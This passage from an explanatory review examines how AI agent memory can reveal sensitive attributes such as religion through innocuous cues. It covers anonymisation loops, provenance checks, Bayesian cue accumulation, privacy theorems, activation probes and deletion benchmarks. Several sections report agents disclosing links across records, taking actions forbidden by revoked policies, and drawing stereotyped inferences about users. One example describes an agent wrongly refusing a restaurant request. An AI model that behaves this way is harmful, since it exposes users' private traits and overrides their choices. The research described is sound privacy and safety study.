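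Staab and colleagues, whose Reddit study showed that masking names and places left many cues behind, later proposed a method that goes after the cues directly. In adversarial anonymisation, one model plays the attacker and another the editor:

1. The attacker reads the text, guesses the attribute and explains which details led to the guess.
2. The editor rewrites those details and leaves the rest alone.
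3. The attacker tries again on the new text.
4. The loop ends when the attacker can no longer make a good guess, or after a fixed number of rounds.

An agent could run this loop on each entry before saving it. "Asked for a month of meals to eat before dawn" might become "asked for a month of early breakfasts", and then "asked for a month of meal ideas". The last version no longer suggests Ramadan, but it also leaves out when Sam wants to eat.

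Yan and colleagues made the feedback more precise with TRACE, which gives the editor the attacker's reasoning and a list of the words that received the most attention inside a language model just before it made its guess. They tested it on text, some of it synthetic, that implied attributes such as age, location and gender. Unlike the placeholder studies, this one directly measures protection against inference.

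Their headline result is that attackers' accuracy fell from around 50% to below 5% on freely downloadable models. But this combines TRACE with a second technique, which appends a string that makes the attacker's model refuse to answer, so it doesn't show what rewriting achieves by itself. Yan and colleagues argue that rewriting alone cannot prevent inference, especially for attributes with few possible values, such as gender, because an attacker can always guess. The refusal string would be of little use in an agent's memory because the researchers tuned it against prompts that ask for the attribute. An agent planning Sam's team dinner gets no such prompt, but may still let the inference shape its suggestions.

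Passing the test shows only that one attacker failed on one piece of text. The entry may stay in memory for years, and the company will probably replace the model that reads it with a better one, which may infer what the attacker could not. A loop that checks entries separately will also miss any conclusion that emerges only from several of them together. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) raises this problem for write-time checks in general.

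In Kaneko and colleagues' simulations, anonymising session summaries before storage and instructing the agent to limit its replies each reduced how much a model could infer from the accumulated record.

### Checking where an entry came from

A rule can also depend on an entry's provenance, meaning where the information came from. One example is "Store only what the user said." To apply this rule, the system links each entry to a message, and a checker tests whether that message supports the entry.

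A rule that each memory entry must follow from what the user said is easier to check than a rule against sensitive entries. The checker has all the evidence it needs for the first rule, but whether an entry is sensitive can depend on later tasks and entries that the checker can't see. If two reviewers disagree about whether an entry follows from a message, they can point to the words in question. Dash and colleagues used GPT-4o for a similar check, rating whether ChatGPT's entries followed from the user's history.

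A provenance rule also blocks "Sam is Muslim" without anyone having to decide whether religion is on the list of sensitive subjects or whether the guess is right. It therefore catches over-inferences about harmless subjects too.

Some designs already store the necessary information. Alqithami (2025), in *Forgetful but Faithful*, proposes a memory that records each item's source and a sensitivity score, so that someone can later find out why the agent kept or deleted it. Users may also welcome a record of the source. In *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026), a study of how people disclose disabilities to AI assistants, participants were more accepting of a remembered detail when the assistant told them where it came from, and they also cared whether it was relevant to the task. Neither the source test nor the relevance test depends on the category of information.

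Provenance reduces privacy, because somebody can check an entry against its source only if the source still exists. *JustMem* (2026), which describes a memory system for long conversations, warns that its provenance links can be used to recover the original text. A company that deletes old chats to protect its users can no longer show that the memories it stores about them are accurate.

A model that summarises conversations can break a provenance rule in ways a simple check will miss. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a user asks for a farewell dinner restaurant that will suit a colleague who doesn't eat meat. The memory writer records that the user is strictly vegetarian, and three weeks later the agent refuses to recommend a steakhouse for the user's own birthday. The entry has a real source that contains most of its content, but it describes the wrong person. ConMem caught only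 5 of the 15 entries that mixed people up in this way.

Merging entries causes a different error. Each of Sam's three requests could have an accurate entry linked to the right message, but if the system combines them to save space, the summariser might produce "fasts from dawn, doesn't drink, and is unavailable at midday on Fridays". Sam never mentioned fasting. A checker that only tests whether the entry has sources will find three and approve it. To catch the error, it would have to split the summary into separate claims, find support for each, and repeat this whenever the memory changes. Such checking is hardest for background summaries like ChatGPT's.

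Even a perfectly enforced provenance rule would let through a diagnosis that the user mentioned in passing, along with every cue, such as Sam's request to keep Friday middays free. The rule works only against explicit entries the agent inferred, so it needs to be combined with a rule on sensitive topics that users state themselves.

### A gate that has to make the inference

A gate can block "Sam is Muslim" without inferring anything, because the memory writer has already drawn the conclusion and the gate only needs to recognise that the entry is about religion. It can block "keeps Friday middays free" for hinting at a religion only if it connects Fridays with the midday prayer, and it probably has to look at Sam's meals and recipes as well. The gate has then made the inference that the rule was supposed to prevent. A less capable gate would avoid the inference only because it missed the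 cue, so it wouldn't block the entry.

Developers could do some of this reasoning in advance by listing known cues, such as pre-dawn meals or free Friday middays, and blocking any entry that matches. The gate then wouldn't have to infer anything about a particular user. But the list would never be complete, and it would also block the entry that keeps the nurse's Fridays free for physiotherapy. If the gate instead blocked Friday entries only when it suspected a religious reason, it would treat users unequally. The nurse's agent would remember to keep Fridays free, while a Muslim user's agent would keep booking meetings during prayers.

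It also matters whether the gate's own reasoning is kept, because that reasoning can contain sensitive inferences. Adversarial anonymisation produces a written guess about the user, with the evidence for it, in every round. HealthJev keeps some of the lessons that JevGate rejects, marks them as having negative value, and excludes them from later searches. That makes sense for mistaken medical lessons, but a privacy gate that did the same would collect in one place the details its users most wanted forgotten.

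Running the gate on the user's own device would keep this reasoning away from the company. MemPrivacy's models, which have between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, are small enough to make this realistic. They process an ordinary message in about half a second, although Chen and colleagues measured this on a data-centre chip, not a phone. But a small model may miss inferences that a much larger cloud model can make. If it doesn't connect a month of pre-dawn meals with Ramadan, it will let the request through to a cloud model that does. Lin and colleagues also point out that local processing doesn't protect summaries that later leave the device.

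The gate could also run in a short-lived, isolated session that returns only "store" or "reject" and deletes everything else. Secure hardware could keep the session hidden even from the company operating it. Lin and colleagues describe Opal, a system that updates and summarises an agent's memory inside such hardware so that the host computer can't read the contents.

Whether this is enough depends on what the user objects to. Somebody who doesn't want any machine to work out their religion gains nothing from a gate that infers it and then discards it. Users who object only to what an agent keeps or acts on have less reason to mind, but the gate can't make up for what the rest of the system keeps. If Sam's old chats remain searchable, the agent can draw the same conclusion from them the next time Sam asks about dinner.

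## Why can a memory with no sensitive entries still reveal the attribute?

Suppose a gate has kept "Sam is Muslim" out of memory but let in three ordinary entries: Sam wanted a month of pre-dawn meals, asks for recipes without alcohol, and keeps Friday middays free. Each entry makes it a little more likely that Sam is Muslim. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives their combined effect. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

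### Adding up the cues

The rule is simplest in terms of odds. If 2% of the agent's users are Muslim, the odds that Sam is one of them start at 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. Each cue then multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the cue is among Muslims than among everyone else. Say this is 8 for the pre-dawn meals, 6 for the recipes and 5 for the Fridays. If the cues are independent of each other within each group, the calculation is:

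odds = 1/49 × 8 × 6 × 5 = 240/49 ≈ 4.9

Odds of 4.9 to 1 are a probability of about 83%.

| Cues in memory | Probability that Sam is Muslim |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| Free Fridays only | 9% |
| Alcohol-free recipes only | 11% |
| Pre-dawn meals only | 14% |
| Recipes and Fridays | 38% |
| All three | 83% |

No entry looks sensitive on its own, because none alone raises the probability above 14%. A gate that checks one entry at a time would therefore store all three. Deleting the strongest cue, the pre-dawn meals, still leaves the probability at 38%, 19 times the starting figure.

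A gate could instead keep a running total. It would accept the meals (14%) and the recipes (49%), then refuse the Fridays because they would raise the total to 83%. The Fridays are the weakest cue, and the gate would refuse them only because they came last.

The starting odds also matter, and they can come from an entry that has nothing to do with religion. If memory includes Sam's address, and a fifth of the people in that neighbourhood are Muslim, the same three cues raise the probability that Sam is Muslim to 98%.

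Real cues are rarely independent. Many of the non-Muslims who eat before dawn might be athletes in training, who also tend to avoid alcohol. The recipes would then add less evidence once the agent knows about the meals. If the recipes' likelihood ratio fell from 6 to 2, the combined probability would drop from 83% to 62%. Correlation can also raise the probability. Muslims who fast are probably more likely than other Muslims to attend Friday prayers, and if that raised the ratio for Fridays from 5 to 9, the combined probability would rise from 83% to 90%.

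Repetition is an extreme case of correlation. Three requests for pre-dawn recipes in the same month are close to being a single cue, so they support a probability of about 14% that the user has the attribute. Treating them as independent would give 91%, which is far too high. These figures show what the entries support, but a language model may not do this arithmetic and could reach a different conclusion.

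### The limit on any useful memory

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that access to a database should not let anyone learn something about a person that they couldn't learn without it. Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, proved that no useful database can meet this standard in general. In their example, a database reveals the average height of women of different nationalities. Someone who already knows that Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman can combine that fact with the database to work out her exact height, which neither reveals alone.

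Their proof generalises the trick by deriving a random-looking string from the useful facts in the database and using it as a key to encrypt somebody's secret. The encrypted secret is harmless until someone who has it also sees the database, which lets them rebuild the key and decrypt it. As Dwork and Naor put it, "the obstacle is usefulness itself", because a database from which people learn nothing new cannot supply a key.

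The theorem shows that such outside knowledge exists for every useful database, not that anyone has it, and Dwork and Naor call their adversary "arguably contrived". The theorem is also about statistical databases, so it doesn't measure how much an agent's notes about one person reveal. But to interpret Sam's entries, an agent needs only the common knowledge that Muslims fast from dawn during Ramadan, which language models learn in training.

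Dwork and Naor also explain why encryption doesn't have this problem. The recipient of an encrypted message has a key and an eavesdropper doesn't, but a database's legitimate user and its attacker can be the same person. Similarly, Sam's agent has to read about pre-dawn meals to plan them, and the same model can connect them with Ramadan.

In 2011 Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala published a "no free lunch" theorem for data privacy. It shows that no method can guarantee both privacy and usefulness without assumptions about how the data arose. If any correlation is possible, even a harmless-looking output might be perfectly correlated with the secret. A developer can therefore promise that an entry about Fridays is safe only under certain assumptions about who keeps Fridays free. The theorem doesn't establish which assumptions are true, so it can't show that Sam's memory leaks.

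Kifer and Machanavajjhala, in *Pufferfish* (2014), made such assumptions part of the definition of privacy. A developer using their framework specifies the secrets to protect, the pairs of secrets that an observer shouldn't be able to tell apart, and a set of plausible ways in which the data could have arisen. Here the pair would be "Sam is Muslim" and "Sam is not Muslim". For every possible output o, every pair of secrets s₁ and s₂, and every plausible account θ of how the data arose, the system must satisfy:

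P(o | s₁, θ) ≤ e^ε × P(o | s₂, θ)

The same must hold with s₁ and s₂ swapped. The number ε sets the strength of the guarantee, and smaller is stricter.

The ratio of the two probabilities is the likelihood ratio from Sam's example, so Pufferfish limits how far the output can shift the odds. Sam's three entries have a combined ratio of 240, which corresponds to an ε of about 5.5. An ε of 1 would cap the ratio at 2.7 and keep the probability that Sam is Muslim at about 5% or below. But even the weakest entry has a ratio of 5, so the agent couldn't store any of the three unchanged.

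Pufferfish can specify exactly what a memory should hide, and Lin and colleagues note that this can include a fact whose evidence appears across many messages. But the guarantee holds only if the real world matches one of the listed accounts, so for Sam somebody would have to describe how diets, schedules and many other habits vary with religion. The guarantee can also fail with repeated use. In *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy*, Bai, He and colleagues (2026) point out that a method can leak nothing when run once and reveal the entire dataset when run again. They prove what extra conditions prevent this, and an agent would need those conditions because it consults its memory constantly.

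### Differential privacy protects something else

Dwork and Naor's own alternative to Dalenius's standard is differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can change a system's output. A randomised procedure K is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D₁ and D₂ that differ by one record, and any set of outputs S:

P(K(D₁) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(K(D₂) ∈ S)

If an insurer consults such a database, Terry Gross's chance of getting coverage barely depends on whether her record is in it. Her height can still be disclosed, even if she was never in the database. The guarantee is only that her taking part won't cause the disclosure.

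Suppose the company behind Sam's agent publishes differentially private statistics about a million users. Nobody could tell from them whether Sam was included, but Sam's agent would still read Sam's entries. Applying differential privacy to the agent's replies doesn't work well either. If the protected record is Sam's whole history, the agent has to answer almost as it would with an empty memory, so the memory is of little use.

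If each entry is a separate record, the agent can still combine many entries to personalise its replies, but Sam's religion may affect many of those entries. Under the standard conversion that Lin and colleagues describe, the guarantee for a fact that changes k records weakens from ε to kε. With an ε of 1, the cap on the likelihood ratio is about 20 for three entries and about ten trillion for thirty, which is too high to give useful protection. A method designed for the whole group of entries could give a better bound, but it would have to hide more of what makes the memory useful.

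Dwork and Naor expect the guarantee to weaken as groups get larger, because a statistical database is supposed to reveal facts about large groups. But in Sam's memory, the group is a month of one person's messages. *A rigorous and customizable framework for privacy* (2012), an earlier paper on Pufferfish, proves that differential privacy assumes independence between records. If Sam is Muslim, the entries about meals, alcohol and Fridays have a common cause, so they are not independent.

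### When the useful cue is the revealing one

Privacy and usefulness unavoidably conflict when the detail a task needs is also a cue to the attribute. Any record precise enough to keep Sam's Friday middays free is also precise enough to be evidence of that attribute. The agent could broaden the entry to "no meetings at lunchtime", which is a much weaker cue, but that would block lunchtime meetings on the other four workdays.

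The agent often doesn't need the revealing detail, or doesn't need it for long. Sam wants pre-dawn menus for one month. If the agent deletes that entry afterwards, it loses almost nothing useful, and the probability falls from 83% to 38%. The agent can also record that Sam is unavailable on Fridays without recording a reason or an address that would make the cue stronger.

Different tasks may also need different cues. The model that arranges meetings needs the Fridays but not the meals, so it could use an entry that puts the probability of the attribute at only 9%. The model that plans menus needs the meals and recipes, which together put it at 49%. This separation applies when the agent reads its memory, and it fails when a single task, such as planning a team dinner on a Friday, gives the agent a reason to retrieve every entry.

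### Joining records

Yang and colleagues built MemJoin to test whether agents reveal sensitive links that exist only across several conversations. In one example, a user asks an agent to note the date of an appointment, and later mentions the code used to book it. Another conversation includes a public directory entry that lists it as the code for a counselling programme at a named clinic. The conversations show that the user is in counselling only when they are combined.

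The benchmark has 288 synthetic cases of this kind. For each, three checking models had to agree that no single conversation established the link, and at least two had to find it in the full history. The agent then got an ordinary task that didn't require the link, such as writing a packing list for the appointment, and an instruction not to volunteer private facts the task didn't need.

Yang and colleagues ran each case three times and counted a disclosure if at least two replies named the service, place and date and connected them to the right person. Disclosure rates ranged from 5.9% to 13.9% across six memory systems. The rate was 22.9% when the model received the full original conversations and zero when it received no history.

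The memory systems led to fewer disclosures than the full history, partly because they lost information. LangMem had the lowest disclosure rate, but it gave the model all three details in only 60% of trials. A-Mem, which had the highest rate of the memory systems, always supplied them. In 15 of the 40 cases where A-Mem led to a disclosure, the same model had not disclosed the link when reading the original conversations. Reorganising information into memory can therefore make a model more likely to state a link. These results come from a model with nine billion parameters, far smaller than those in leading products. Across seven models with up to 31 billion parameters, the rates ranged from 0.7% to 20.1%.

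Yang and colleagues then altered what the model received from memory:

| Change | A-Mem: cases disclosed | A-Mem: tasks completed | MemGPT: cases disclosed | MemGPT: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 20.2% | 11.1% | 18.1% |
| Mask or generalise personal values | 0% | 5.2% | 0% | 7.0% |
| Remove names and identifiers shared between records | 5.6% | 19.2% | 1.4% | 20.6% |
| Keep only the first record retrieved | 0% | 13.2% | 0% | 16.0% |

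Masking values stopped the disclosures, but the agent then completed fewer tasks than it did with no history (12.8%). Removing shared names and identifiers stopped most disclosures and barely changed the completion rate. That rate somewhat overstates performance, because some tasks count as complete only if the reply omits unrelated personal details, and vaguer replies are more likely to omit them. Replies became less helpful on tasks that depend on content, and refusals with A-Mem rose from 7% to 14%.

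Even so, the experiment shows that disclosure depends on the connections between records as well as the values in them. In 207 cases where the service, place and date all stayed visible, removing the shared names and identifiers cut disclosure from 16.4% to 7.7% with A-Mem and from 15.0% to 1.9% with MemGPT.

This defence would protect Sam less. The entries about meals, recipes and Fridays have no shared name to remove, because the agent assumes that everything in Sam's account is about Sam. The closest equivalent would be to stop the model from seeing the entries together, as happens when it gets only one record. MemJoin's links are also certain once somebody has all the pieces, whereas Sam's entries only make a conclusion likely. The benchmark counts a link only if the agent states it in full.

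### Deleting the statement but not the cues

Deletion has the same weakness. Suppose Sam once mentioned being Muslim and later deleted both the memory and the chat. The three ordinary entries would still support an 83% probability that Sam is Muslim.

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *MemCut*, tested whether combined clues can reveal a secret, using 456 secrets in fictional conversations that ran for one to three months. For each secret, they wrote a direct statement and about eight other messages that imply it in various combinations. No single clue revealed a secret, but the clues together did in 96% to 99% of cases.

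In one study, a secret counts as forgotten only if the system has deleted the direct statement of it and broken every combination of clues that implies it. The minimal cut is the smallest set of clues whose deletion achieves this. It averaged three messages and never exceeded five, so forgetting should require only a few well-chosen deletions.

In practice, the systems rarely chose well. After they deleted the statement and everything derived from it, a model given the surviving clues could still recover 85% to 99% of the secrets. When each system deleted ten more messages, which a model picked from 20 search results, 39% to 76% were still recoverable. The main problem was the search, which looked for messages resembling the user's request and found only about half of the clues. In one case, a user wants the agent to forget that their company hired a firm owned by the finance chief's wife.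 The clues concern a contract, the firm's ownership and a marriage, and they share little wording with the request.

Asking the agent about the secret may falsely reassure a user. In one configuration, the agent could answer only 10% of the questions after the extra deletions, but the surviving messages still revealed 44% of the secrets. The researchers call the share of these revealed secrets that the agent's own search misses "hidden risk", here (44 − 10)/44, or about 77%. A better search tool or a different question could expose them.

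The researchers designed every secret to have a trail that proves it, so real chats may contain fewer or weaker trails. It is also harder to define when a weaker trail has been cut. Deleting any one of Sam's three cues brings the probability below 50%, but returning it to 2% requires deleting all three.

### Conclusions that outlive their source

An agent's memory also holds material derived from older entries. *MEMOREPAIR* (2026) warns that summaries, cached outputs and learned procedures can remain visible after their source is gone. The survey *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that a claim in a user's profile can stay active after the system has removed the conversation it came from.

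Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) measured this in *AfterDeleteBench* using invented codes. They gave an agent a code, built a summary of its memory, and deleted the original message. A single question then recovered the code in 68% of 200 cases, and in 64% of another 200 with unfamiliar types of code. Matched agents that had never seen the codes produced none of them, so the model wasn't guessing. But the summary was just the old messages joined together, so this result mainly confirms that deleting an original doesn't delete its copies.

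Another of their experiments is closer to Sam's situation. The researchers stored the parts of each code in separate records, along with a rule for combining them, so that the full code appeared nowhere. Three models rebuilt the full code in 62% to 99% of cases. When one part was missing, none could rebuild it, but they usually revealed the other parts.

Saleh and colleagues found that recovery fell to zero if the system also removed every summary that drew on the deleted message and rebuilt it from what was left. *When Evidence Changes* (2026) reports a similar result for medication records. Its systems removed a revoked document, or the entries derived from it, before the next use, and the revoked drug didn't reappear in any of 288 later uses. Both results depend on knowing which sources each summary or entry came from.

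Deleting everything derived from a message could also destroy useful memory. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) explains that memory systems show older memories to the model that writes new ones, so one message can influence many later entries. Such a deletion wouldn't remove Sam's cues either. The entry about Fridays came from a calendar request, so it would remain after the system deleted everything derived from "I'm Muslim."

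Some memory systems keep outdated facts and mark them as revoked instead of deleting them. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) tested five such systems with company policies, such as whether personal data may go to outside vendors. Two returned revoked policies together with their replacements, one only after the researchers changed a default setting. Both ranked the revoked policy first every time, and agents acted on it in 43% of trials. Filtering out the revoked records reduced this to zero.

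The filter worked less well once agents could save their own decisions. In 356 runs on one system, an agent followed a revoked policy and the researchers stored its decision as a separate record. Even with the filter on, the next agent took the forbidden action in 72% of those runs, rising to 83% by the third round. The filter removed the policy but not the decision based on it. When decisions went through the system's ordinary process for adding memories, only 22 of 358 remained as current records, and the next agent took the forbidden action in 7.5% of runs.

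The same thing could happen to Sam, although Shen and colleagues didn't test personal attributes. Suppose an agent guesses that Sam is Muslim, books a halal restaurant and records the booking. Sam notices the guess and deletes it, but the booking record remains, and it is an accurate account of what the agent did. A later model could easily treat it as stronger evidence that Sam is Muslim than anything Sam asked for.

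## Does a model form the inference even when nothing is stored?

Suppose Sam's memory contains no entry about religion and no booking that hints at one. When Sam asks for help with a team dinner, the system retrieves the old chats about meals, recipes and Fridays. As the model reads them, it may infer in its activations that Sam is Muslim, without writing the conclusion anywhere. In scripted conversations full of stereotyped cues, small open models form something like this inference, and it affects some of their answers. The evidence from real conversations is much weaker.

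### Reading an attribute from activations

A language model represents each word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, which it revises layer by layer. In Llama 2 13B, an open model from 2023, each list has 5,120 numbers. To build a probe for age, say, researchers collect conversations with users whose ages they already know. They run the model on each conversation, save the list from one position and layer, and fit a weight to each number so that the weighted sum separates one age group from the others. For a new conversation, the probe computes:

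p = σ(θ · h)

Here h is the list of numbers, θ is the set of weights, and θ · h is the weighted sum. The function σ turns that sum into a probability. The probe reads the model's activations without changing them.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, built an early application of this method, a dashboard beside the chat window that displayed probe readings of the user's age, gender, education and social class. They trained the probes on conversations in which GPT-3.5 or Llama 2 played a user with a given attribute. The probes were 94% to 98% accurate on further conversations of the same kind. When 19 people tried the dashboard, its readings of their age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average after six turns. Across all turns, the readings were right more often for men than for women.

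Those first accuracy figures are less impressive than they look. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained simple classifiers on the words and letter sequences in the same synthetic conversations, without a language model's activations, and they were 92% to 98% accurate. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 had written the users to display the attribute, so the classifiers could identify it from the wording alone. Garg concludes that the probes' scores can neither establish nor rule out that the model represents its user's attributes.

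The same problem would arise with Sam. The model's activations can't contain more information about Sam than the text that produced them, and that text includes the meals, the recipes and the Fridays. A probe that learned to combine those cues could detect Sam's religion even if the model had never combined them itself.

### Information a model has and information it uses

Even a well-designed probe shows only that an attribute can be decoded from the activations, not that the model's answer depends on it. A model's activations might clearly encode Sam's religion even if it chooses a restaurant based only on the alcohol-free recipes. To test whether the answer depends on the attribute, researchers have to alter the activations and see whether the answer changes.

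One way is steering, which adds a vector to the activations while the model writes its reply. Chen and colleagues asked their chatbot about transport to Hawaii, and it suggested both direct and connecting flights. After they steered it towards a user of low social class, it said there were no direct flights. For each attribute, they tested 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, and steering changed the answers in the expected direction for at least 28.

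This proves that the activations can influence the answer, but not that the model was relying on them before. A large enough change to the activations can produce behaviour that would never have occurred otherwise. Removing information is a more direct test, because a change in the answer suggests that the model had been using what the researchers removed.

### Miso soup and clothing design

In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) used templates to write the user's side of 14,000 conversations, which let them control every cue. Each simulated user begins with an introduction that may or may not state an attribute, then asks for advice about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits over six more rounds. Some users mention neutral items such as bread, while others mention items stereotypically associated with a group, such as miso soup with Asian people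 or beer with men. The researchers tested age, gender, race and social class on three open models with seven to nine billion parameters: Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2.

They trained their probes only on the introductions, including some that gave no information about the user, so the training data didn't include miso soup. If a probe predicts "Asian" after a conversation about miso soup, the model's activations must have come to resemble those for a user who said they were Asian. A classifier that only counted words in the introductions couldn't link miso soup to being Asian, so this design avoids most of Garg's objection.

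After six rounds of stereotypically Asian topics, the probe on Gemma classified the user as Asian in 98.8% of conversations, compared with 7.4% after neutral topics. On Llama, the figure rose from zero to 24.6%. The probe may partly be detecting the model's association between miso soup and Asia rather than a conclusion about the user.

Asking the models directly revealed almost none of this. When users who hadn't stated their identity asked "What is my race?" or a similar question, the models named the stereotyped group at most 2% of the time. Indirect requests revealed more for some groups. For example, after a conversation on stereotypically Asian topics, the user asked Llama for a story about attending a festival from "my culture", and it wrote about Korean street food and K-pop. So Sam could ask an agent "What is my religion?", get a polite refusal, and wrongly conclude that it had made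 no guess.

Stating an identity helped prevent wrong inferences, but not always. Some simulated users, such as a man who enjoys designing clothes, said they belonged to one group and then discussed topics associated with another. For some groups, including white and non-binary users, the probe on Gemma predicted the stereotyped group in 56% to 74% of conversations and the stated group in 24% to 39%. On Llama, the probe predicted the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time. Gemma's answers to indirect questions also mentioned the wrong gender more often. An agent may therefore still infer that a nurse is Muslim after the nurse says "I'm not Muslim", although the study didn't test religion.

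Neplenbroek and colleagues then tried to correct the models by steering them with the probes' own weights. Steering towards the user's stated identity worked well. At the end of the conversation, the models ranked that group as the most likely in more than 77% of cases, and in every case for many groups. But when the user had stated nothing, steering towards "no information" mostly failed, and answers to indirect questions mentioned the stereotyped group more often than before. One possible reason is that the probes had learned "no information" from bare greetings, which have little in common with a long chat about hobbies.

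Sam needs the second kind of correction, because users must disclose an identity before they can steer an agent towards it, and Sam has chosen not to disclose one.

### Finding the effect and taking it out

In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) compared pairs of five-turn dialogues to find where in a model cues to a user's race, gender or age take effect. Both dialogues in a pair covered the same topics, but every user turn in one contained a cue, such as a Kwanzaa celebration or a playground game, while the other had neutral details instead. Both ended with a request for five film recommendations. The researchers ran 50 pairs for each of nine groups on five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

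Cues associated with Black people and with children shifted the recommendations of all five models, while cues associated with white people shifted none. To locate the effect, Yan and colleagues ran a model on the neutral dialogue but replaced its activation at one layer, at the end of the request, with the activation from the cued dialogue. They then measured how far this moved the model's next-word prediction towards its prediction for the cued dialogue. They repeated the swap at every layer and kept the ten layers with the largest shifts for each model and group. In the groups with strong effects, larger differences between the two dialogues' activations at those layers correlated with larger changes in the recommendations, with a highest correlation of 0.87.

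They averaged the differences for each attribute to get a direction v of length one, and removed it while the model wrote its answer:

h′ = h − α(v · h)v

Setting α = 1 deletes the part of the activation that lies along v. Higher settings, up to α = 5, had the largest effects. In dialogues with cues to both race and age, the share of Qwen3-8B's recommendations associated with a racial group fell by about 6 percentage points at α = 1 and 13 points at α = 5. Mistral's share of gender-associated films fell by about 1 point at α = 1 and by 17 points at α = 5.

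At α = 5, the formula leaves minus four times the original component instead of deleting it, so the edited activation still carries the information, with its sign reversed and at four times the strength. The edit may still be useful for reducing stereotyped recommendations.

The edit reduced general ability only slightly. Accuracy on a sample of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, fell by at most 0.6 points at α = 1 and 2.8 points at α = 5. But the edit significantly reduced the targeted content in only seven of 18 combinations of model and attributes, and it left content associated with the other attribute unchanged in only three of those seven. Removing the race direction from Qwen3-8B also reduced age-associated films by about 10 points.

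On a broader measure of how far the recommendations moved, the edit usually did better than an instruction to ignore demographics, which sometimes backfired on Mistral. But on Llama, the instruction cut gender-associated films by 7.6 points in dialogues with cues to race and gender, while the edit slightly increased them.

Yan and colleagues didn't check whether a probe could still recover the attribute after the edit. They also say that their design can't distinguish a demographic inference from a response to the cue's topic. A user who mentions Kwanzaa might get films about Black families because the model has inferred that they are Black, or because Kwanzaa came up.

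### Real conversations

Subject matter seems to be the better explanation when people write their own messages. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) used tens of thousands of conversations between chatbots and people hired through data-labelling platforms. The participants had reported their own attributes, including religion in one dataset and political stance in the other.

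The researchers asked Kimi K2.6, a much larger model than those in the scripted studies, to classify users from a single conversation. With its step-by-step reasoning turned off, it scored 58.8 out of 100 on religion, while always choosing the most common answer would have scored 59.9. It beat that baseline on only two of seven attributes, gender and English proficiency. Probes on two smaller models beat simple baselines for nearly every attribute, including religion and political stance, but not by much. When the probes had to choose between two equally common groups, where guessing scores about 50, the best result was around 70.

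To see whether attributes affected advice, the researchers ended each conversation with the same questions, including some about what salary to request in a new job. Where groups differed significantly, the largest gap between any two averaged $342 and never exceeded $883, while individual conversations could shift the suggested salary by up to $20,000. The topic of the conversation was generally the best predictor. Users who had discussed luxury travel got higher figures, and those who had mentioned a tight budget or a job search got lower ones.

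So an agent can treat Sam differently without concluding that Sam is Muslim. A month of chats about eating before dawn could shift its advice directly, and a rule against inferring religion wouldn't apply because the agent made no such inference. The effect can still be uneven across groups, because topics vary with people's backgrounds. Younger users in one of the datasets talked more about finding a job, which helps explain why they got slightly lower salary figures.

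These results are only partly reassuring, because each test used one conversation, whereas Sam's agent can retrieve several weeks of them. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) reports that models can identify people's politics from posts that aren't explicitly political, and accuracy improves substantially when researchers combine the predictions from many posts by the same person. That study measured the models' written guesses, not their activations, but more text would probably help a model form the inference internally too.

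### Removal that fools one classifier

A developer might try to make the attribute unrecoverable instead of having the model avoid it. Adversarial removal trains three networks together. An encoder turns text into a representation, a task classifier uses the representation for the intended task, and an adversary predicts the sensitive attribute from it. The encoder is trained to make the classifier accurate and the adversary inaccurate. When the adversary does no better than chance, the attribute appears to be gone.

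Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested whether adversarial training removes demographic information from a network's encoding of text. They trained small networks on tweets, either to tell positive from negative ones or to detect whether a tweet had mentioned another user. Each encoder was also trained to make an adversary, a classifier that predicts demographic attributes from the encoding, less accurate. In the positive-or-negative task, the adversary's accuracy on the writer's race fell to 49%, where chance is 50%. The researchers then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier with the same design as the adversary on the same data. It identified race 56% of the time, and nearly 60% on tweets that the encoder hadn't trained on.

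| Task and attribute | New classifier, no removal | New classifier, after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mentions, race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mentions, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mentions, age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

The adversary scored about 50% in all four cases. The encoder had probably learned to evade that particular adversary, which had to keep adjusting as the encoder changed. The new classifier had more time to learn because the encoder was fixed. Training against five adversaries at once reduced the leak in the first case to 54.8%, but with ten the network couldn't learn its main task.

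Song and Shmatikov (*Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, 2019) found that a network can learn attributes that nobody trained it to recognise, which they call overlearning. They trained a network to classify faces by gender, and a second classifier could predict race from its representations with 62% accuracy, compared with 43% for always guessing the most common group. The result was almost the same when they trained the gender network on faces of only one race.

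Adversarial removal cut the accuracy of the inference from 62% to 53%. Song and Shmatikov then trained their own network without removal and learned to convert the censored representations into that network's uncensored ones. This "de-censoring" raised accuracy to 59%, recovering about two-thirds of the loss. Removal could also hurt the main task more than it reduced the leak. In a network that estimated a Twitter user's age, it cut accuracy on age from 76% to 58%, but lowered a classifier's accuracy at identifying the author only from 38% to 34%.

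Linear concept erasure offers a firmer guarantee. One version trains a probe, deletes the direction the probe uses, trains another probe on what remains, and repeats until new probes fail. A later method, LEACE, calculates the edit in one step and ensures that no linear probe can do better than a constant guess on the data used to fit the edit. Yan and colleagues, who removed only one direction per attribute, suggest it as a stronger alternative for future work.

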